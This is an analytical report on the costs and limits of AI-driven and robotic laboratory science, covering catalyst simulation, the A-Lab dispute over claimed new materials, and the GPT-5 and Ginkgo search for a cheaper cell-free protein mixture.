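- Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, describes a search led by the Toyota Research Institute that spent about $2.50 on electricity per compound identified. The team chose six compounds to make and reported one new crystal.
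- A group led from Singapore searched the same class of compounds a year later and made two.
- Researchers at MIT generated millions of candidates for materials with unusual quantum properties and synthesised two, according to MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*.

Making the materials is still the slow part. A materials scientist quoted by Dairaghi estimates that a chemist can produce one or two new materials in five years. At that rate, a longer list of predicted compounds helps only if it helps chemists choose better what to make next. GNoME ranks compounds mainly by stability, but a stable compound can have no practical use.

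### Simulated catalysts

Newer systems try to predict how well a material will work, as well as whether it can exist. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (Song, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) presents CatDT, a group of language-model agents that simulate a catalyst. Given a crystal structure and a short description of the reaction, the agents use scientific software to work out which surfaces the crystal exposes, how the reaction proceeds on them and how fast it runs. Song and colleagues say this takes 5 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 6 to 30 hours of expert labour. But in their own search for new catalysts, each candidate took between half an hour and six hours.

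They tested CatDT on seven known catalysts and report that every prediction was between half and twice the experimental value. The table compares some of the predictions with the measurements. Activation energy describes how much a reaction speeds up as the temperature rises.

| Catalyst and quantity | Predicted | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper on zirconium oxide: methanol per site per hour | 1.27 | about 1.4 | 0.9 |
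| Nickel under titanium oxide: propylene per site per second | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Nickel under titanium oxide: activation energy (kJ/mol) | 54 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Nickel–gallium: carbon monoxide relative to methanol | 3.1 | about 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Palladium–molybdenum: activation energy (kJ/mol) | 87 | 28 | 3.1 |

The palladium–molybdenum result is well outside the stated range. This matters because it was the only test Song and colleagues describe as a blind prediction, with no earlier calculations for the catalyst. They note that 87 is close to 78, but 78 is the measured value for a different catalyst that the original experimenters used as a comparison. CatDT did identify a reaction route that agrees with the experimental evidence.

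A factor of two is also a lenient standard for an activation energy. At 200 °C, if everything else stays the same, an error of just 2.7 kJ/mol doubles or halves the calculated reaction rate, and an error of 59 kJ/mol changes it by a factor of about three million.

Even if every rate CatDT predicted were within a factor of two of the actual rate, it could reliably rank two catalysts only when their predicted rates differed by more than a factor of four, because one prediction could be double the actual rate and the other could be half the actual rate. That would be accurate enough to discard poor candidates, whose rates can be hundreds of times lower than the best, but not to replace the later rounds of a search like the ETH group's, where output rose from 0.9 to 1.1 grams an hour.

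Song and colleagues then used CatDT to look for a cheaper way to turn propane into propylene, an ingredient of plastics. The best candidate, nickel covered with zirconium oxide, had a simulated rate about five times that of the platinum–tin catalyst used in industry. The search covered more than 20 candidates in less than a week on one processor. The nickel catalyst would still be faster if the simulation were off by a factor of two, but the result is only a simulation, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether the catalyst can be made.

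Other agents have an even weaker link to experiments. In *Catalyst-Agent*, Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani (2026) report that their agent needed an average of 1.4 to 3.4 trials per successful catalyst, depending on the reaction. When they chose candidates and changes at random, at most about one in six trials (17%) succeeded. Each trial was a calculation, and a success meant that certain molecules stuck to the simulated surface with about the right strength. The researchers confirmed some of the results with DFT. The agent therefore saves computing and expert time, but its effect on the number of laboratory tests is still unknown.

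### Predictions far from the data

All of these models do best on candidates that resemble their training data, because similar examples leave little room for error. For less similar candidates, many patterns fit the known examples equally well but give different predictions. AlphaFold, for instance, does poorly on many proteins with no known relatives and on antibodies, which vary a lot, according to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*. It has few related sequences to compare for those proteins and no consistent pattern to find in antibodies.

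Larger models can extend the range of materials for which predictions are accurate. GNoME made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although its training data left them out. However, the researchers judged accuracy by comparison with density functional theory (DFT) calculations. If those calculations leave out disorder, a model trained on them will too, and correcting the error will require measurements of real crystals rather than more DFT calculations.

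New measurements are most useful where predictions are poor, because measuring something unlike what has been tested before can improve predictions for everything similar to it. Confirming a reliable prediction changes little. However, the laboratory that runs the experiment pays its full cost and gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose the first structure from an unexplored protein family costs $100,000 to measure. The structure is worth $60,000 to the laboratory that measures it, and the better predictions it allows for related proteins are worth $5,000 to each of 50 other laboratories. The total benefit is $310,000, but the laboratory would lose $40,000 by doing the experiment.

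Mohnen and Gans argue that AlphaFold can worsen this problem by making experiments on familiar proteins more attractive. After its release, the archive gained more structures of known proteins in new shapes, but fewer from new protein families and fewer with entirely new folds. Later models will be trained on this archive, so they may improve on the details of familiar proteins but not much on unfamiliar ones. Public funding can counteract this. The high-throughput US programme, which ended in 2017, chose proteins from large families in which nobody had yet measured a structure.

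## Robots for the hands-on work

After a laboratory chooses its candidates, it has to make and measure them. Robots mainly reduce the hands-on labour for each experiment, which is l in the cost formula. In the worked example, a robot that left a quarter of this labour to people would save $6,000 per campaign but also cost $6,000, so the laboratory would break even.

### What the machines do

*Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop* (Kim, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a metal powder that helps electricity turn carbon dioxide into propylene. The team used robots for most of the usual steps.

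A robot dispensed metal solutions in different proportions into 15 tubes. It moved the tubes to a shaker and then to a bath at 50 °C, where it added a liquid that turned the dissolved metals into solid particles. It separated the particles in a centrifuge and rinsed them three times. After 12 hours in a drying oven and 10 minutes in a mill, the powders went back to the robot, which mixed them into inks. Another robot dropped the inks onto small electrodes.

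To test the catalysts, the researchers ran ten electrolysis cells side by side and collected the gas in vials. A machine fed the vials into a gas chromatograph one at a time, and software calculated the amount of each product. Software that controls such machines can also log every command and reading.

The 2.1 hours the team took to test 30 catalysts covers only the electrolysis. Analysing the 90 gas samples then took 21 hours, at 14 minutes each. Making the powders took about 15 hours, drying 12 and preparing the inks 2, so a round of 30 catalysts took about 52 hours if the steps ran one after another.

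### Fixed lines, mobile robots and flow systems

In a fixed line, the machines stay in place and samples travel between them, usually in standard plates. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), an NPR story, describes such a line at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, where a track runs between one-armed robots in glass enclosures. In a project with OpenAI, the company ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or about 165 a day. Fixed lines work well when many samples need the same treatment, but a new procedure may require a different layout.

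A mobile robot carries samples between instruments, so a laboratory can keep using equipment designed for people. The best-known example is the mobile robotic chemist that Burger and colleagues presented at Liverpool in 2020. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and found a catalyst mixture about six times as active as the ones it started with. The fixed robot Adam could start more than ten times as many experiments a day, but they were much simpler. According to Huerta and colleagues, the cloud laboratory at Carnegie Mellon combines the two approaches, using mobile robots to carry samples between its stations.

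Flow systems, like the one in the flow-chemistry campaign, avoid most of the handling because pumps carry the ingredients through the reactor to the measuring instrument. The software can change the conditions just by adjusting the pumps or the temperature. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Artificial Chemist, a flow system that tuned tiny light-emitting crystals. But larger solids can block the tubing, and one reactor can run only one set of conditions at a time. The ETH group's catalyst recipe would be poorly suited to a flow system because it involves gels and powders.

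### What people still do

Kim and colleagues made their stock solutions by hand. Catalysts that were at least 95% copper would have needed very small volumes of the other metals, which the robot dispenses less accurately, so the team made extra solutions at a fifth of the usual strength. Silver nitrate was unstable in solution, so the robot had to dispense it as a powder.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, also needs human help. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that work stops at night when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that people also did the cleaning and refilling.

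Other faults come from the materials. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists clogged dispensers, mixtures that set too early, instruments that drift and reagents that age. It concludes that such physical problems stop automated laboratories more often than slightly poor choices of experiment do.

Technicians also do unplanned work. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that trained staff notice leaks and odd behaviour, and can often correct them on the spot. If nobody is in the room, the same fault can affect every experiment in the queue. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that designers should expect failures and plan for people to step in, including by controlling the robots remotely.

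### How often people have to step in

Laboratories rarely publish how often their robots need help. One exception is a colour-mixing system described in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023). In its longest run without human help, the system worked for 8 hours and 12 minutes, completed 387 commands and made about 120 colours.

Long runs require very reliable machines because a single failure can stop the run. If each command succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 387 commands has a 2% chance of finishing. At 99.9% the chance is 68%, and at 99.99% it is 96%.

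The 8-hour run was the system's best, so its average run was shorter. Even if faults came only once every 8 hours on average, at random times, just one 16-hour night in seven would pass without a fault. A machine that stops at midnight may stand idle until morning. A week of continuous running would produce about 21 faults, and a technician would spend more than 10 hours fixing them at half an hour each. The mobile robotic chemist's eight-day campaign suggests that much better reliability is possible, at least for a procedure that stays the same.

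In the flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues, seven of the 30 runs were unusable, a failure rate of 23%. The software restarts a campaign by itself after most faults, but waits for a person if the same fault would happen again, as with an impossible recipe or a programming mistake.

Figures for staff hours are even harder to find, partly because researchers often time only the machines. *LabApprentice* (2026) divides each run of a laboratory robot into reasoning, robot movement, instrument reading and waiting for steps such as heating, but leaves out waiting for the operator. Tests of error handling can also overstate what a system can do. *AI for Science in Space* cites a score of 97.5% on 200 deliberately introduced test cases, but notes that this measures how well the system inspects and reasons about errors, not whether it can physically recover from them.

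### The A-Lab dispute

Faults that stop a robot are easy to notice, but *AEGIS* (2026), which presents software for monitoring liquid-handling robots, warns that some failures raise no alarm. The robot finishes its run, and the bad data go into the model that chooses the next experiments. The A-Lab's best-known campaign shows how much can go wrong in the analysis even when the handling works.

In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had chosen the targets from a database of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Software then determined whether each synthesis had worked and changed the recipe if it hadn't. People later reground some samples and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets,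 for a total of 43.

X-ray diffraction identifies a crystal by the angles at which it scatters X-rays, which appear as a pattern of peaks. The software calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match doesn't prove the structure is right, because another material might fit just as well.

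Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. They found errors in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

- In 24 cases, the data showed no sign of the predicted order, the same problem as with many of GNoME's crystals, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
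- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly, sometimes missing large peaks.
- In 8 cases, the structure that the A-Lab fitted to the data was different from the one it had set out to make.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already in the standard database of crystals.

Some compounds had several of these problems. One target contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the two metals had been in their predicted positions, the pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21°, but the peak was missing. The rest of the pattern matched an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment known since ancient Egypt. For some of these, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the atoms were ordered, because elements such as tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost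 equally.

The A-Lab's researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in *Nature* with *Author Correction*, which explains that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work.

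| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Targets that the A-Lab made by itself, as reported in 2023 |
| 43 of 58 | The same, plus two that needed human regrinding and more heat |
| 36 of 57 | Targets that the correction confirms |
| 0 | Materials new to science, according to Leeman and colleagues |

The correction is probably the better guide to what the A-Lab made, because the A-Lab team had the original measurements, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But the correction uses a lenient standard. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that it counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The critics were largely right to dispute that the materials were new, and the correction no longer claims they were.

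The cost of a discovery depends far more on how success is defined than on whether the count is 41 compounds or 36. The lower count raises the average time per compound only from about 10 hours to 11. But if the goal was to make materials new to science and the campaign produced none, all of the money went on failed attempts.

The main problem was the analysis, not the robots. Leeman and colleagues found the automated handling impressive but considered automatic analysis of this kind of X-ray data "not yet reliable". The Liverpool agent also went wrong most often in the analysis.

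Careful human analysis is a possible remedy, but it takes time. If an expert needed three hours per pattern, checking all 41 would take 123 hours, or about three working weeks. The robots finished the whole campaign in 17 days. Papers can also repeat an error after it has been corrected. *AEGIS* cites the A-Lab as a reminder that an experiment can fail even when the robot runs, but still gives the original figure of 41 out of 58.

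The A-Lab also had a hard task, because many predicted compounds don't form as predicted. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three were previously unreported compounds with a predicted ordered structure, and a fourth formed an ordered structure that nobody had reported before. Ten formed disordered versions. Three others were already known, but the researchers found this out only in a later, more thorough literature search.

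### The catalyst search said to take 5 weeks instead of 60

Huerta and colleagues write that the search for a propylene catalyst took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, which would be a twelvefold gain. The original study by Kim and colleagues gives a baseline of about 34 weeks, which makes the gain roughly sevenfold. Huerta and colleagues don't explain their estimate, but it may come from dividing the 300 catalysts the team tested by five a week.

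The 34-week figure comes from a simulation. Kim and colleagues fitted a model to their 300 results and used it in place of laboratory experiments. They then used Bayesian optimisation to search for a good catalyst at a conventional pace, which they generously set at 12 catalysts a week, in rounds of six. Over 34 weeks, that is about 400 catalysts.

Most of the time saved comes from testing more catalysts each week. If the team tested all 300 catalysts in the 5 weeks, it tested 60 a week, five times the conventional rate. The rest comes from needing 300 catalysts instead of about 400.

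Much of the higher testing rate comes from running ten cells at once and storing the gas in vials, so that the cells didn't have to wait for the chromatograph. A technician could use the same cells and vials. The robot helped most clearly in making the powders, where Kim and colleagues calculate a 34-fold acceleration over manual work. They count human labour as well as output, so the figure doesn't mean that each powder was ready 34 times sooner.

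The study's headline figure, an acceleration of about 165, is also a combined score that includes human labour. But Trienens Institute's *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026), a profile of one of the study's leaders, describes the search as about 165 times faster. At that speed, 34 weeks would shrink to less than a day and a half, which is less time than a single round of 30 catalysts took.

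The score helps separate the effect of the equipment from that of the decisions. Increasing the size of each round from 6 to 30, while using Bayesian optimisation throughout, raised the score about 33-fold. The remaining factor of 5 came from human expertise. After each round, the researchers edited the model that chose the next catalysts, for instance by giving more weight to elements that had worked well.

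So none of the reported gain came from removing people from the decisions, and Bayesian optimisation did worse without their help. But the researchers built the simulation from data produced by the human-guided search, so it may favour that search.

### Gains other than wages

A robot can work nights and weekends, but running all 168 hours of the week instead of the usual 40 can multiply its output by at most about four. According to Sisson, the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If so, most of the difference must come from something else, such as handling many samples at once.

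Having robots run experiments overnight can also improve how the experiments are designed. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told NPR that she used to rush the design because she still had to do all the pipetting. She now spends longer on the design and lets the robots run the experiment overnight.

Robots can also make repeated samples more alike, and Kim and colleagues got consistent results when their robot repeated a synthesis. This reduces the number of repeats needed. If a robot halves the random variation between samples, one sample gives as precise a result as the average of four made by hand. But consistent results can still be inaccurate, since a badly calibrated pipette makes the same error in every tube.

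Automatic records are more complete than most handwritten notebooks, which makes it easier to trace a strange result to a particular bottle or instrument. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions the software ordered, those that occurred and those an instrument measured. A command log covers only what the software ordered, so it may show that a robot dispensed half a millilitre when a blocked tip delivered much less. The laboratory therefore also needs sensors or checks.

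Robots keep people away from some hazards too. In the propylene search, the robot added hydrazine, a toxic and corrosive chemical, to hundreds of tubes. People still had to mix the hydrazine solution by hand, but could do it in bulk. Robots also create new dangers. The Livermore paper mentions unexpected movements, spills and damage to the laboratory.

### When a technician is cheaper

Setting up a robot takes time, even if the laboratory already owns one. Suppose a chemist needs 20 hours to program and test a new procedure, and the robot then saves 12 minutes of work per sample. The laboratory recovers those 20 hours after 100 samples. If it needs only a dozen, a technician who spends 15 minutes on each will finish them by hand in 3 hours.

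Language-model agents could make shorter jobs worth automating. If an agent cut the set-up time to one hour, the break-even point would fall to five samples. However, someone still has to test the procedure on the actual machine, and retest it every week if it changes that often.

Delicate work is harder to automate. *Labference* (2026) tested two general-purpose robot controllers on a weighing task. These controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In 50 trials each, one chose the right weight 20% of the time and completed the task 16% of the time, while the other did so 18% and 8% of the time. At these rates a technician would have to redo most of the weighings, though better controllers may soon do much more.

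Mistakes are also more serious when a step can't be undone. For example, a robot that adds too much acid may ruin a sample that took days to make. *LabRobFail* (2026) therefore studies robot failures in simulation, using more than 20,000 recorded operations, to help robots recover without trial and error on real chemicals.

Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells automated laboratories, writes in *What is an autonomous lab?* that people still did the "overwhelming majority" of experimental work by hand in 2025. Even highly automated projects use manual work for one-off jobs. Kim and colleagues, for example, made a large batch (20 grams) of their best catalyst by hand for further tests.

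## Reagents, consumables and instrument time

Every test uses materials and instrument time, even if no person touches it. These are the costs r and t in the formula, and in the worked example they make up $60 of an experiment's $200 cost. If software and robots removed 90% of the thinking and hands-on labour, the experiment would cost $74, and materials and instrument time would account for 81% of that. Removing the rest of the labour would save only another $14.

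Software can help reduce spending on materials by choosing fewer tests or cheaper ingredients. But each test still needs enough material for the instrument to detect a result, and enough time for the reaction to happen. Total spending on materials can rise if cheaper experiments lead the laboratory to run more of them.

### The GPT-5 search for a cheaper protein mixture

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its DNA into living cells and growing them. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers instead break open bacteria and keep the liquid that contains the protein-making machinery, called the extract. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, building blocks and a source of energy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the method suits quick testing but gets expensive at scale, and that its many ingredients interact in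 hard-to-predict ways.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to try to minimize the cost per gram of making a green fluorescent protein. The protein glows, so an instrument can measure the yield of a whole plate without purification. The two companies funded the work, and all the researchers are their current or former employees.

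GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding four copies of 78 mixtures, plus controls. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed 20-microlitre reactions, kept them at 30 °C for about 20 hours and measured their glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next plates.

In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram. The best earlier recipe, published by Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, cost $698 per gram. The six rounds themselves used 480 of the plates:

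| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results; staff improved the stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Staff had begun adding ingredients that GPT-5 suggested |
| 4 | 48 | New DNA, better extract, internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and Olsen's paper |
| 5 | 62 | Similar approach to round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Designs also scored against a checklist written by experts |

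People chose the problem and wrote all the programs that ran the robots. Eight people made batches of extract, five made stock solutions, and eight prepared materials and moved them on and off the machines, though some did more than one of these jobs. Six others monitored the laboratory remotely. Staff also tested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher than in plates.

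The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much came from GPT-5's new tools, the paper, or the better DNA and extract. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory developed the earlier recipe, called the new one "broadly similar" to his own.

Before GPT-5 was given the paper, it suggested one of the paper's main ideas, replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA (NTPs) with cheaper ones (NMPs). But some older published mixtures already contained NMPs, so the idea could have come from GPT-5's training data.

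### Where the 40% saving came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The cost per litre fell 23%, from $1,676 to about $1,283, and the yield rose 27%, from 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre. Together, these changes lowered the cost per gram by 40%.

The earlier recipe contained 30% extract by volume and 8.7 nanomolar (nM) DNA, which together accounted for more than 90% of its cost. All the best new mixtures contained 25% extract and 5 nM DNA. But Smith and colleagues list these amounts as the defaults for their reactions, and the robots added the same volume of each to every well. GPT-5 mainly chose the other ingredients.

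The published figures make it possible to estimate the effect of each change:

| | Cost per litre | Yield (g/L) | Cost per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipe | $1,676 | 2.4 | $698 |
| With less extract and DNA | $1,347 | 2.4 | $561 |
| With cheaper other ingredients as well | $1,283 | 2.4 | $535 |
| With the higher yield as well | $1,283 | 3.04 | $422 |

Using less extract and DNA accounts for about 50% of the $276 saving, changes to the other ingredients for 10%, and the higher yield for the remaining 40%. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the changes are counted. If the higher yield is counted first, it accounts for just over half.

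GPT-5's choices could therefore explain between about 10% and 60% of the saving, depending on how much of the higher yield came from the better DNA and extract. Its share could be larger if its mixtures kept the yield from falling when the reactions contained less extract. Olsen and colleagues found that the yield of their recipe was quite sensitive to the amount of extract.

The comparison also uses a yield that Olsen and colleagues measured in their own laboratory with their own extract. That may not matter much, since their recipe's yields at three sites were within about 9% of each other. Running both recipes side by side with the same extract and DNA would be a better test.

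### What the $422 leaves out

The $422 covers only the ingredients of the final mixture. It excludes the cost of finding that mixture, including plates, robots, staff and calls to GPT-5.

If the search cost $200,000, a user saving $276 per gram would have to make about 725 grams of protein to recover that. One 20 µL reaction makes only 0.06 milligrams, so a research laboratory would never make enough by itself. A manufacturer could recover the cost in a single 1,000-litre batch, which would make about 3 kilograms if the yield stayed the same at that scale.

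Many small users could also share the cost by buying the mixture. Ginkgo Bioworks sells a version developed in the project, the *CFPS Economy kit*, at a list price of $90, apparently for 1 millilitre. That is about 70 times the ingredient cost of the $422-per-gram recipe. Ginkgo says the kit gives over 40% more protein per dollar than its standard one, so customers do benefit, but they still pay far more than $422 per gram.

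The saving may also not carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve others. Six yielded enough to show up on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. A litre of mixture costs about the same whatever protein it makes, so a protein with a tenth of the yield costs ten times as much per gram. Olsen and colleagues made more than 20 different proteins with their recipe, though they used a different set of proteins and different tests.

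### Whether reagents dominated the cost of the search

Smith and colleagues write that experiment costs in autonomous laboratories are "dominated by reagents and consumables, not personnel". Their own search is a good test of this claim, although they don't give its total cost.

The 580 plates held about 4.5 litres of reactions. At the final recipe's price, the ingredients would cost about $6,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because early mixtures may have contained more expensive chemicals. Each reaction plate also needed its own plate of stock solutions, bringing the total to about 1,160 plates. If each plate cost $10, they would add $11,600.

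One technician working full-time for six months at $60 an hour would cost about $60,000, several times as much as these materials. More than a dozen people helped prepare materials, though probably not full-time. Labour may therefore have cost more than reagents, even in this highly automated laboratory.

If a laboratory instead buys its mixture ready-made at $90 per millilitre, 4.5 litres would cost about $400,000, and reagents would easily be the largest expense. Part of the higher price covers the supplier's labour, such as growing the bacteria and making the extract. Reagents are therefore most likely to be the largest cost when a laboratory buys them ready-made.

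By contrast, labour made up most of the cost of the search by Olsen and colleagues. They tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work, which would cost $10,500 at $60 an hour. The reactions totalled 37 millilitres. Their small-molecule ingredients cost $8.35, and the extract and DNA would add roughly $57.

At the same pace, testing 36,000 mixtures by hand would take about 5,100 hours and cost more than $300,000. The robots helped most by replacing this work. But the earlier, smaller search achieved a bigger improvement, reducing the cost of all the ingredients except extract and DNA from $4,083 per gram, for a widely used older mixture, to $60. The first large savings are usually easier to find than later ones, so this doesn't mean people search better than GPT-5.

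Jewett has asked whether people or AI agents would do better if both could use robots, which led Ginkgo to plan a contest. The original plan was to pit a top scientist against OpenAI's latest models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. 张 (Zhang) reports in a Chinese news article, *AI杀入科学家“主场”！*, that Ginkgo later opened the contest to any scientist and planned to run it from mid-October to the end of 2026. The robots test every team's recipes, starting with the same green protein. This should be a fairer comparison of how well people and agents choose mixtures, because both sides get the same equipment.

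### Cheaper ingredients and smaller volumes

Simplifying what goes into each test can reduce the cost of materials. *A simplified and highly efficient cell-free protein synthesis system for prokaryotes* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture reduced from 35 core components to 7, with two of the usual steps in making the extract left out. Automation can also make the ingredients cheaper. Technology Networks reports that an automated method cut the cost of preparing a cell-free system by 95%. Such improvements help every later experiment that uses the same materials, however the laboratory chooses its tests.

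Miniaturisation, or running the same test with less material, is another way to cut costs. The saving depends on the price of the mixture. The table shows the cost per well, assuming two $10 plates serve 384 wells.

| | 20 µL reaction | 2 µL reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made mixture at $1,283 per litre | $0.03 | $0.003 |
| Plates | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total with home-made mixture | $0.08 | $0.05 |
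| Bought mixture at $90 per millilitre | $1.80 | $0.18 |
| Total with bought mixture | $1.85 | $0.23 |

Using a tenth of the volume cuts the cost by 88% with the bought mixture but only by about 30% with the home-made one, because the plates cost the same and are a larger share of the total when the mixture is home-made.

Small volumes are also harder to dispense accurately. At first, copies of the same mixture on Ginkgo's plates varied by more than 40%. The staff diluted some stock solutions so that the machine could add larger volumes, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

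Better stock solutions saved a lot of material by reducing the variation between copies of a reaction from 40% to 17%. With 17% variation, the average of four copies has an error of about 8.5%. Reaching the same precision with 40% variation would take 22 copies, more than five times as many.

Packing many tests onto a plate can also change the results. Smith and colleagues compared the same 20 µL reactions in three kinds of container. In a tube, the liquid spreads out and takes in plenty of oxygen, but much less of its surface touches the air in the narrow wells of a 384-well plate. The table shows the yields of two of the new recipes, in grams per litre.

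| | Tube | 96-well plate | 384-well plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest recipe in tubes | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Best of the six in 384-well plates | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 |

The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield of the six best recipes in 384-well plates. A laboratory that chose a recipe from the plate results alone could have missed it. The difference between the two recipes in tubes is small compared with the measurement error, but the difference between tubes and plates is far too large to be due to chance.

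The cheapest recipe in tubes, at $422 per gram of protein, would cost about $4,400 per gram in plates. Another recipe, which costs $430 in tubes, would cost about $1,800 in plates, compared with roughly $6,700 for the earlier recipe. The result for plates may be more useful to automated laboratories, although yields in plates varied a lot and the figure for the earlier recipe is an estimate.

Smith and colleagues dealt with the problem by screening in plates and then retesting the best mixtures in larger wells and tubes. This is usually a good compromise, because the cheap plate test only has to be accurate enough to keep the best candidates on the list.

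### Measuring throughout a flow experiment

A flow system can waste much of its material because the pumps keep using chemicals between measurements. The software normally takes a reading only after the liquid coming out has stopped changing. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, explains in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction means waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement. An eight-hour day then gives only 16 to 24 measurements.

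In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Abolhasani's group uses the waiting time to collect data through dynamic flow experiments, in which the conditions change continuously while a sensor keeps measuring. Labcompare's *Study: Dynamic Flow Experiments Increase Materials Data 10-fold in Automated Labs* reports that the system can take a reading every half second.

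Each small portion of liquid goes through different conditions, so the software has to match every reading with the conditions that produced it. If the pumps slowly raise the share of one ingredient from 10% to 50%, and the liquid takes ten minutes to reach the sensor, a reading at 12:30 reflects the mixture that entered at 12:20. Neighbouring portions also mix along the way, and the software has to allow for this, so the group measured how long liquid stays in the reactor. They then compared the dynamic results with ordinary ones taken after the flow had settled.

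According to NC State's *Prof. Abolhasani and Colleagues Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery*, the method collects at least ten times more data than previous techniques and sharply reduces costs and environmental impact. At a flow of 0.1 millilitres a minute, an ordinary measurement taken after 30 minutes uses 3 millilitres of chemicals. Collecting ten times as much data from the same flow would reduce this to 0.3 millilitres per measurement.

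A reading every half second gives 1,200 readings in ten minutes, but most are nearly identical to the readings around them, so they add much less information than 1,200 independent readings would. Even ten times as much useful data doesn't make a discovery ten times cheaper, because a model may need measurements from a completely different part of the search space. Pumps can change a concentration smoothly, but they can't change gradually between solvents that don't mix.

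The method also depends on a fast sensor. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025), a thesis by a member of the group, describes optical instruments that measure the material in real time. If each measurement took 14 minutes, as the gas analysis did in Kim and colleagues' catalyst search, most of the changing liquid would pass by unmeasured.

### Faster measurements and stopping early

A faster measurement can reduce instrument time and labour. The green protein is an extreme example, because an instrument can read its glow directly in the plate. To measure other proteins, Olsen and colleagues added a radioactive ingredient, dried samples of each reaction on paper, washed them several times and counted the radioactivity. To see the proteins' sizes, they left gels on a detecting screen for at least three days. Screening 36,000 mixtures this way would have been far more expensive.

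But a protein that is easy to measure may not be the one a laboratory needs. Olsen and colleagues point out that the green protein is also unusually stable and easy to make, so they tested their recipe on other proteins. A search can therefore save money on each measurement and still need expensive follow-up tests.

Laboratories can also save instrument time by stopping tests that are clearly going to fail. Ginkgo's robots took a quick reading of each plate before incubation to check that it contained the extract and the protein standards. A plate that fails this check doesn't have to occupy the incubator for 20 hours, although its ingredients are already lost.

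It is riskier to stop a test because its early results look poor. In the ETH catalyst search, each test occupied a reactor for about 16 hours. If the researchers could identify half of the recipes as poor after 8 hours and stop testing them, the average would fall to 12 hours, a saving of 25%. They might save less, because four reactors ran side by side, and stopping one helps only if someone can reload it while the others continue. Stopping early also wouldn't recover the day or more already spent making each catalyst.

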